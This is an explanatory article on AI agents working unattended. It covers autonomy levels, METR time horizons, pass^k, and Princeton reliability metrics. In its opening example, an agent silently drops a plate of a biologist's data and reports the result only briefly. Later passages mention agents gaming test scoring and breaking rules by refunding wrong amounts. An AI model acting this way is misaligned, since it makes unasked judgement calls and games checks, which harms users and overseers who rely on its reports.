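# Whether AI agents can work unattended, and which tasks still need human judgement

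## What does it mean for an AI agent to work unattended?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool is any function the model can trigger, such as running code, searching the web, editing a file or sending an email. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent keeps acting and responding to the results, sometimes for hours, and people increasingly leave it to work alone. How well that goes depends heavily on the task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls made by customers' agents. Programmers can run tests that expose many of an agent's mistakes within minutes, but much scientific research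 has no comparably quick check.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of "agent". *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that stresses models directing their own processes and tool use. Working independently and directing one's own process are different properties, since an agent can choose every step itself and still wait for permission before each one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 commercial products, set a working threshold of at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, plus the ability to change things on a computer, not just talk about them.

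### One night with a dataset

Suppose a biologist has tested 352 compounds on a line of cancer cells. She grew the cells in twelve plates of 96 small wells each, put each compound into one well on each of three plates, and left eight wells per plate untreated as controls. A machine measured the growth in every well. At seven in the evening she gives an agent the files, tells it only to find the compounds that slow growth and have a report ready by morning, and goes home.

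The model starts by writing a plan: load the files, check them, compare each compound with the controls, rank the compounds, and write up the results. It then outputs a request, in a fixed format, to run a few lines of code that open the files. The model cannot run code itself, so the software around it, called the scaffold, runs the code, adds the printout to the model's input, and calls the model again. The printout shows the expected 1,152 rows. The model then requests the average reading for each plate. Eleven plates have similar averages, but every well on plate 7, including the controls, reads about 40% low. The model writes a line of code that drops plate 7, ranks the compounds on the other eleven, and by nine o'clock has produced a tidy report that names 14 compounds.

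The scaffold supplies the tools, the memory and the loop that keeps the run going. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of steps. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its basic unit as a state, an action and an observation. Here, the state is the current files, the action is the code, and the observation is the printout. The biologist can read the whole trajectory in the morning.

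Whether it was right to drop plate 7 depends on why its readings were dim. If a fault in the measuring machine dimmed the whole plate evenly, dividing by the plate's own controls would have corrected the readings, and 88 compounds have lost a third of their data unnecessarily. If the plate dried out in the incubator, the cells were sick and dropping it was sensible. The code runs without an error message in both cases, and the files don't show which one happened. The biologist might know, because she may remember that plate 7 sat on the bench during a fire drill.

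"Judgement" here means choosing or assessing a step when no stated criterion or quick test settles whether it is right. Which steps need judgement can change. If the lab had written down a rule to exclude any plate whose controls fall 30% below the average, deciding whether to exclude plate 7 would have taken only arithmetic.

The biologist can undo this choice by deleting one line of code and running the analysis again. She could not do that if the agent had tidied the folder by overwriting her only copy of the raw readings, or had emailed the 14 names to a partner company. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with a reasonable amount of effort or money. That depends on the surroundings as much as on the command. A nightly backup, for example, would let her restore the overwritten file. In Anthropic's study, 0.8% of tool calls were classified as irreversible. The figure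 is rough because Claude did the classifying and saw each call in isolation. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, wants organisations to define checkpoints where a person must approve what the agent does, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

### Who is watching, and when

The usual terms for supervision are also used in arms control. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (human in the loop), those that fire on their own while an operator can override them (human on the loop), and those that fire with no human input (human out of the loop). DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) generalizes the terms to any automated process, in which a human is directly involved, oversees the process, or is absent.

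A human in the loop must approve or supply certain steps before the agent continues. The biologist would stay at her desk and approve each piece of code. A human on the loop watches and can step in, but the agent doesn't wait for approval, so she might keep the run open on a laptop during dinner. In unattended operation, the agent's actions take effect without a person reviewing them first, and she can be asleep. Human Rights Watch classed a supervised weapon as fully autonomous when the supervision was too limited to matter. Similarly, an agent should count as unattended if its run is open on a laptop but nobody is in the room to watch it.

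An agent's steps can run unattended even when its results don't take effect until someone reviews them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a customer, the self-driving company Nuro, that runs research agents overnight to raise scores on its evaluations. The agents hand back finished code changes for people to review in the morning. The biologist's arrangement is similar if the agent works on a copy of her data and she reads the report before ordering anything. But she will be reviewing a conclusion, and the report's methods section may mention plate 7 only briefly.

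The way people supervise agents is changing quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls came from agents with a human in the loop in some way. In Claude Code, its programming agent, new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so people seem to move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. In August, Anthropic changed the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans so that a separate automated check examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Manual approval returns only if the agent cannot make progress, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

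A check like that could well protect the raw readings, but there is no reason it would stop a harmless line of code that drops plate 7.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers were classifying this kind of arrangement long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled vehicles and arms for underwater search and recovery. Their scale had ten levels, from a person who does the whole job to a computer that acts on its own. In the middle, the computer carries out an action if the person approves; one level up, it announces the action in time for the person to stop it. This is the difference between having a person in the loop and on the loop. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' agents by risk, adopts the levels of agent autonomy from Feng, McDonald and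 Zhang (2025), *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, and traces them back through the levels of driving automation to Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user's involvement, and they name each level after the role left to the user. They illustrate it with an agent researching the economic impact of generative AI, holding the model, tools and environment fixed while the level changes. The same exercise works for the plates:

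- Level 1, operator. The biologist plans and runs the analysis, and the agent helps on request. It takes no action that calls for subjective judgement unless she invokes it. She finds plate 7 in her own chart.
- Level 2, collaborator. They divide the work, and she can take over any part at any moment. If the agent has the cleaning and she has the interpretation, she can see in their shared document that a plate has gone.
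- Level 3, consultant. The agent leads for long stretches and comes to her for expertise and preferences. She can comment, pause it or send it back, though she may have no way to take the controls. It asks her whether anything odd happened to plate 7.
- Level 4, approver. The agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential. She can list beforehand the actions that need her approval. Few people would think to list "dropping a plate".
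- Level 5, observer. The agent makes every decision. She can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

For plate 7, the important change comes between Levels 3 and 4, when the agent stops asking the person who might know the answer. Even at Level 3 it asks her only if it recognises that there is a question, and Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent should know when to consult someone or seek approval. Level 3 is hardly possible overnight, because the agent must either wait until morning or decide for itself.

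Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 products they studied operate across a range of levels. In one chat product, ordinary conversation is Level 1 and a "deep research" mode runs at Levels 3 to 5. Business platforms often involve the user closely during setup and hardly at all once the agent is running.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how able the agent is. A developer can instruct a strong agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple job. That seems right, but it doesn't address whether the chosen level of autonomy is a good idea. Their proposed test comes closer. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then adds more and more user involvement until it passes some threshold of success. The result is the least human involvement at which the agent is good enough, which is much closer to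 what the biologist wants to know, though it is no longer purely a design decision. However, the evaluator needs a score to set the threshold, and there is no score for plate 7.

### Capability, reliability and judgement

An agent's capability is what it can do in at least some attempts. Its reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely it does those things. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability under those four headings.

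Booking a family trip shows the difference between capability, reliability and judgement. Suppose one agent can search the fares, fill in the forms and pay, but when given the same request five times, it books the right dates four times and the wrong month once. It is capable but unreliable. Another agent gets the dates right every time and always finds the cheapest flights when asked for them. But it books two parents with a baby on a connection that leaves 35 minutes to cross an airport at midnight. This agent lacks judgement, even though it met every stated condition.

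Judgement should be kept separate from capability because the two are assessed differently. This holds even if judgement is only capability at vaguer tasks, and better models may well have more of it. An evaluator measures capability, or the consistency of an agent's results, by counting runs that somebody has already marked as successes or failures. If an agent drops plate 7 in all ten reruns, it is perfectly consistent, but the reruns don't show whether it should have dropped the plate. Finding that out takes someone who knows the field, or a further experiment.

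### Fit for what?

Whether a model is ready to work on its own depends partly on how it is used. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. The same agent may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its output before it is acted on, and still be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

A rough calculation shows what else goes into the answer. Let p be the chance that a run contains an error that matters, d the share of such errors that checks catch before they take effect, C the cost of one that gets through, and H the cost of having a person attend. If that person would catch everything, which is generous, leaving the agent alone makes sense when

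p × (1 − d) × C < H

In this example, p is 10% and d is a half, both invented values. If a bad report would lead the biologist to waste $2,000 on retesting the wrong compounds, the expected loss is $100. An evening of her time costs more than that, say $300, so she should go home. If the same agent also controls a laboratory robot that can use up the last of a tissue sample worth $50,000, the expected loss is $2,500, so she should stay or, more sensibly, disconnect the robot. Another way to reduce the risk without changing the model is to improve the checks, for instance by requiring every ranking both with and without any plate the agent wants to exclude.

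Estimating p and d is the hard part. For tasks with known answers, a lab can measure them by running the agent on old cases. For choices like the one about plate 7, no old cases with a settled answer may exist, and averages from easier steps are a poor substitute.

The lab's results apply only to the particular set-up it tested. Staufer and colleagues note that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model, yet they found agent-specific safety documents for only four of the 30 products they examined. Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer gave the agent a new tool that could alter a database, the certificate would lapse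 until the agent had been reassessed.

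## How long a task can an agent finish alone, and how often?

The longer a job runs, the more chances the agent has to get something wrong. Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of how the others went, and one failed step ruins the result. The whole job then succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 12-step job about 89% of the time, but a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. To finish the 100-step job 99% of the time, it would need to get about 99.99% of its steps right.

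Long unattended runs can succeed more often than this suggests, because an agent's steps aren't independent. One reason is that agents repair some of their own errors. When a line of code crashes, for example, the agent reads the error message and rewrites the line. If the agent repairs four out of five errors, a 1% error rate per step falls to 0.2%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 82%. This only helps with errors that show up, though. The biologist's agent was wrong to drop plate 7, but that mistake would not have produced an error message.

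Errors also cluster, because some early mistakes spoil every later step. An agent that misreads the column of compound names at step 3 may go on to rank, plot and describe the wrong compounds. Because of this clustering, p^n underestimates how often an agent finishes a run without error. In 100 runs of 100 steps each, a 1% error rate gives 100 errors. If they fall at random, about 37 runs contain none. If they come in bunches of ten, with one early mistake causing nine more, they affect at most ten runs and leave at least 90 clean. Measuring how often an agent finishes whole jobs therefore requires running whole jobs, because its accuracy on single steps isn't enough to work it out.

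### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has built the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can finish alone, called the time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argued that task length is a natural measure of ability because agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts the agent will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

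METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a task's length. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that gives less weight to one very slow person. If three people finish in 60, 90 and 150 minutes and a fourth gives up, the task counts as 93 minutes long. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly relies on an expert's estimate.

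The agent then attempts every task several times, typically six or eight, in separate runs. METR scores each run as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for passes that the agent got by gaming the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and METR chooses h and β for each agent to match its record as closely as possible. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives

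80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a tenth if β is 0.6. The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length. On this scale, going from one hour to two is the same size step as going from ten hours to twenty.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. METR's human testers have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the code might need much less.

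### The latest figures

METR published its most recent update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original tasks, as well as more open-ended ones, including some tests of judgement on which models did worse than people. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing the news site The Information, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

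The trend was slower in METR's first chart, from March 2025, where the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, measured a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between the two. So growth hasn't slowed back to the old seven-month pace, but the new figure isn't evidence that it is still speeding up.

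Even people who follow this closely have underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, made a median guess of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her guess already looked much too conservative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. If GPT-6 Astra's work week is a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, the year's best horizon is near the top of her range, though METR has since changed the task suite.

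### Is the risk of failure constant?

For unattended work, a 50% success rate is rarely good enough. What does a 12-hour horizon at 50% imply about the length of task an agent can finish 80% or 99% of the time? The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple answer in a 2025 essay on the "half-life" of AI agents. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, however far it has got. This is the p^n calculation again, with minutes in place of steps. The chance of surviving a task of length t is then

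S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. Success halves with each further T50, just as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of 24-hour tasks. Going the other way, it would manage 80% on tasks of about 3.9 hours and 99% on tasks of about 10 minutes.

Under the model, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every agent, which can be checked against METR's figures. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, recorded those figures for several AI models in 2025. For Opus 4.6, a technical note by METR from March 2026 gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its table of corrected values implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

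| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if risk were constant | METR's 80% horizon | Ratio of METR's two figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1h 26m | 28m | 20m | 4.3 |
| o3 | 1h 32m | 30m | 20m | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2h 17m | 44m | 25m | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11h 59m | 3h 51m | about 1h 10m | about 10 |

The half-life model doesn't fit, because all four ratios are larger than it predicts, and the one for Opus 4.6 is more than three times the predicted value. Given their 50% horizons, agents fail on short tasks much more often than they would if the risk of failure were constant. For one-hour tasks, the half-life model gives Opus 4.6 a 94% success rate, whereas METR's fitted curve gives about 81%.

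The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an agent. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would pass six times out of six on only about one task in 64. An agent can therefore fail on a 20-minute task because the task contains something it can't do, largely regardless of how long the task takes a person.

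METR also tried a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis that lets the risk of failure rise or fall over time. It can be written as S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k), where k = 1 is the half-life model. GPT-5's pair of horizons implies a k of about 0.67, and the pair for Opus 4.6 implies about 0.5. A k below 1 means that the risk per minute falls as tasks get longer, as one would expect if the hard tasks defeat the agent early and the easier ones survive. The half-life model therefore underestimates success on very long tasks and overestimates it on short ones. With a 12-hour horizon, a 48-hour task would have a 6% chance of success under constant risk and a 25% chance with k at 0.5.

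Some of the misfit probably comes from how METR fits its curve. The fitting method heavily penalises a curve that predicts near-certain success on a task the agent fails. Agents do occasionally fail very easy tasks, so the fitted curve has a shallow slope, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as having passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would then be a little over 4. Across all the reasonable curves METR tried for recent models, the 50% horizon fell by at most 35% and the 80% horizon rose by at most 100%. Applying both maximum corrections to Opus 4.6 gives a ratio of about 3.3, so the half-life model comes close to fitting only if both corrections are that large.

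At 99% reliability, assuming a constant risk of failure implies that Opus 4.6 can handle 10-minute tasks, while METR's logistic curve, extrapolated that far, implies about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could change the result substantially. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%. That may be right, but no published horizon shows how long a task an agent can finish 99 times out of 100, which people who need that reliability have to know as well as the trend.

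### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's *February 2026 progress report* described its test suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents could already do most of it. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Version 1.1 of the suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and none was longer than 30 hours. The best agents failed so few tasks that very different curves fit the results about equally well. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours.

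METR has responded to the shortage by adding tasks. Increasing the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 lowered the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, and the November suite goes further. But a few tasks can still change a result substantially. When METR dropped the 34 tasks whose text is public, most models' 50% horizons changed by less than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning problems in which the agent has to optimise something, such as making a program run faster. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate because the model is good at optimisation problems in general. If METR is right, much of the jump from five hours to 12 came from the model being especially good at this one kind of work.

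Longer tasks are also expensive to calibrate. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost a million dollars, not counting the work of writing the tasks.

That cost helps explain why METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in the 1.1 suite and estimated the rest. In a March note, METR tried to estimate the resulting error. It found that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably a bit shorter than their listed times, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up at the top of the list. A rough statistical correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours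 40 minutes. METR stresses how uncertain this is, and a cruder correction, capping every task at eight hours, lowers recent models' 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found an error that instead makes the horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that half the people fail looks shorter than it should. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all task lengths by the same factor multiplies every agent's horizon by that factor and doesn't affect the growth rate. An error that increases with task length could affect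 it. ErnestScribbler suspects there is one, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test for it with the data available.

The choice of curve matters less than either of these problems, at least at 50%. In March, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It then tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve for Opus 4.6. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two, and the results generally stayed inside METR's published confidence intervals. This is a fair defence of the analysis, but it depends on those intervals being very wide.

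In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions METR's assumption that a tenfold increase in human time always makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose steadily outside that range. An increase in a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore represents much less progress than a later increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both look the same on METR's chart. In its March note, METR concedes the general point, calling human time a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for a model.

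### From the test suite to real work

METR measured all its horizons up to the 1.1 suite on tasks chosen to be self-contained, clearly specified and scorable by a program. Most of these tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. In other fields, METR has found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

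Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the drop is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents are speeding up the company's own research. The agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. By comparison, for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the half-life model predicts 95% success on a three-hour task, and a logistic curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.6 predicts 82%.

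Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts the same kind of data into horizons. Naam used models' scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, to extrapolate METR's chart. This gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for work inside OpenAI, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes, and 177 times the estimate for Google, which implies about 9 minutes. When Naam compares each company's own models with their own extrapolated scores, the gaps shrink to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

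Those ratios probably overstate the problem. METR never measured a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80%, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Naam also raises the objection that real workloads include tasks nobody could have completed. If a fifth of the jobs at some length are impossible, no agent can reach 80% there. METR's scale is also based on how long newcomers take, so a job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might count as a day or more. Still, these effects would have to be very large to explain a thirtyfold gap. For deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a three-hour job, the 46% figure is a better guide than the work week.

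## Does an agent that can do a task do it every time?

An agent with an 80% average success rate on a set of one-hour tasks may pass four-fifths of the tasks on every attempt and the rest never, or it may pass each task four times out of five. Someone who gives an agent the same job every night needs to know which is true, and can't work that out from the average.

Two measures separate these cases. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

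pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight tries (pass@8 is 99.999999%), but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times.

The right measure depends on whether something can pick out a successful attempt. If a proof checker tests every result, failed attempts waste only computing time, and pass@k is the right figure. If an agent answers customers' emails and nobody checks them, every attempt takes effect, so its owner should look at pass^k.

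Evaluators don't know p, so they run the agent n times on a task and count the successes, c. They then work out the chance that k runs drawn from those n would all be successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With five successes in six runs, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising the observed rate of 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method overestimates on average, because lucky samples raise the result more than unlucky ones lower it.

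Pass^8 is the chance that an agent succeeds on all eight of eight attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. Two agents with the same 90% overall success rate can therefore have different scores. Pass^8 is 43% for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, but 90% for one that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth.

### Putting numbers on reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University define twelve metrics under four headings: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They took the headings from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

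Their main measure of consistency is

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on one task over repeated runs. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that it passes half the time scores 0. An agent at 90% on every task gets (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. An agent that always solves 90% of the tasks and never the others gets 1, at the same accuracy.

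Rabanser and colleagues consider failures that always occur on the same tasks far more manageable than random ones. That is true of repeated work, because the owner can learn which tasks to keep away from the agent. For a one-off job, nobody knows in advance whether it is one of those tasks, so an agent that always fails the same 10% of tasks is as likely to fail as one that fails at random 10% of the time.

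Consistency also covers how the agent gets to its result. Suppose an agent opens a file, checks it, ranks the compounds and plots them on one run, but checks the file before opening it on the next. The mix of actions is identical, so the two runs score 1 on the metric that compares how often each type of action occurs. The metric for order counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here that is two edits for four actions, which gives a score of 0.5. Another metric tracks how much cost and running time vary between runs.

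Robustness is accuracy under some disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers make tools time out or return errors 20% of the time. Separately, they change the tools' interfaces, for example by renaming fields or changing date formats. They also test five rewordings of each task's instructions, written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. If rewording lowers accuracy from 60% to 45%, the agent scores 0.75. The formula compares averages, so an agent that fails the same number of tasks after rewording still scores 1, even if it fails different ones.

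The researchers measure predictability using the agent's stated confidence. After each task, they ask the agent to rate from 0 to 100 how sure it is that it succeeded. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the agent is right. To score it, they group the answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtract the average gap from 1. Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Its score is the share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Confidence unrelated to success would score about 0.5.

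For unattended work, discrimination (whether an agent is more confident in its correct results than in its wrong ones) is more useful than calibration (whether its confidence matches how often it is right). An agent that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its owner knows how many results are wrong but not which ones to check. If an agent's confidence is always 20 points too high but ranks its results correctly, the owner can check the half with the lowest confidence and accept the rest.

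For safety, a language model reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. Each violation gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

The overall reliability score averages the other three headings and leaves safety out, because a rare catastrophe would disappear in an average.

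### What the tests found

The study covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since. Each model attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each also attempted tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the 26 verified ones.

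The protocol calls for five runs of each task under identical conditions. Where the model allowed it, the researchers also reduced the randomness in its choice of each word by setting its temperature to zero. Runs still differ, because computers round off long sums and the rounding depends on details such as how busy the server is. A tiny rounding difference can change one word, which can lead the agent to take different steps.

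The group publishes its scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table compares GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5, using scores from the tracker's pages *Benchmark: GAIA*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
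| Robustness to rewording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

On GAIA, accuracy nearly doubled but outcome consistency barely changed. GPT-5.5 has a consistency score of 0.60 with five runs per task, which means it passed on some runs and failed on others for between 42% and 63% of the questions. The best agents score 0.84, which still implies mixed results on about 17% to 25% of the questions.

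Claude 3 Haiku also scores 0.84 for outcome consistency on GAIA, where its accuracy is 12.9%, because it fails nearly every task every time. Outcome consistency therefore means little without accuracy figures.

Agents were better at repeating the same kinds of action than at repeating them in the same order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.53 for consistency in their order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

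Random tool failures did little damage on GAIA, where 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Rewording the question without changing its meaning did more harm, with scores from 0.66 to 1.00. An agent can see from an error message that something has gone wrong, but a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a different web search and a different answer with no sign of a problem. On τ-bench, where few actions are valid at any point, rewording only slightly lowered the scores of most leading models.

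Calibration has improved in recent models, though every agent was overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination has also improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA some of the newest models do worse than their predecessors. The decline is clearest in Google's Flash models. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, accuracy on GAIA rose from 46.7% to 79.2% and calibration from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest GAIA accuracy of the 15 models, but its confidence is close to useless for deciding which answers to check.

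The researchers also tested how much accuracy rises after discarding the answers with the lowest confidence. For most models on τ-bench, this worked no better than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better, although GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 suggests some ability too.

Recent models broke fewer rules. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a compliance score of 0.36, which means Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule on 64% of tasks, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, so at least one of them must have received the highest rating.

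### How much has reliability improved?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of new models brought only small gains in reliability. Averaged over both benchmarks, the overall reliability score rises from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.87 for the best agent, while accuracy rises from 17% to 75% between the same two. But these scores aren't in comparable units. The shortfall from a perfect score fell by 58% for reliability and 70% for accuracy, so by this measure reliability appears to lag much less.

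The overall score has another problem, which works in the researchers' favour. About three-quarters of the gain from 0.69 to 0.87 comes from predictability. The researchers measure predictability in the overall score with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the agent's confidence and the result. An agent that always claims to be 100% sure gets a score equal to its accuracy, so some of the apparent gain in reliability is just higher accuracy.

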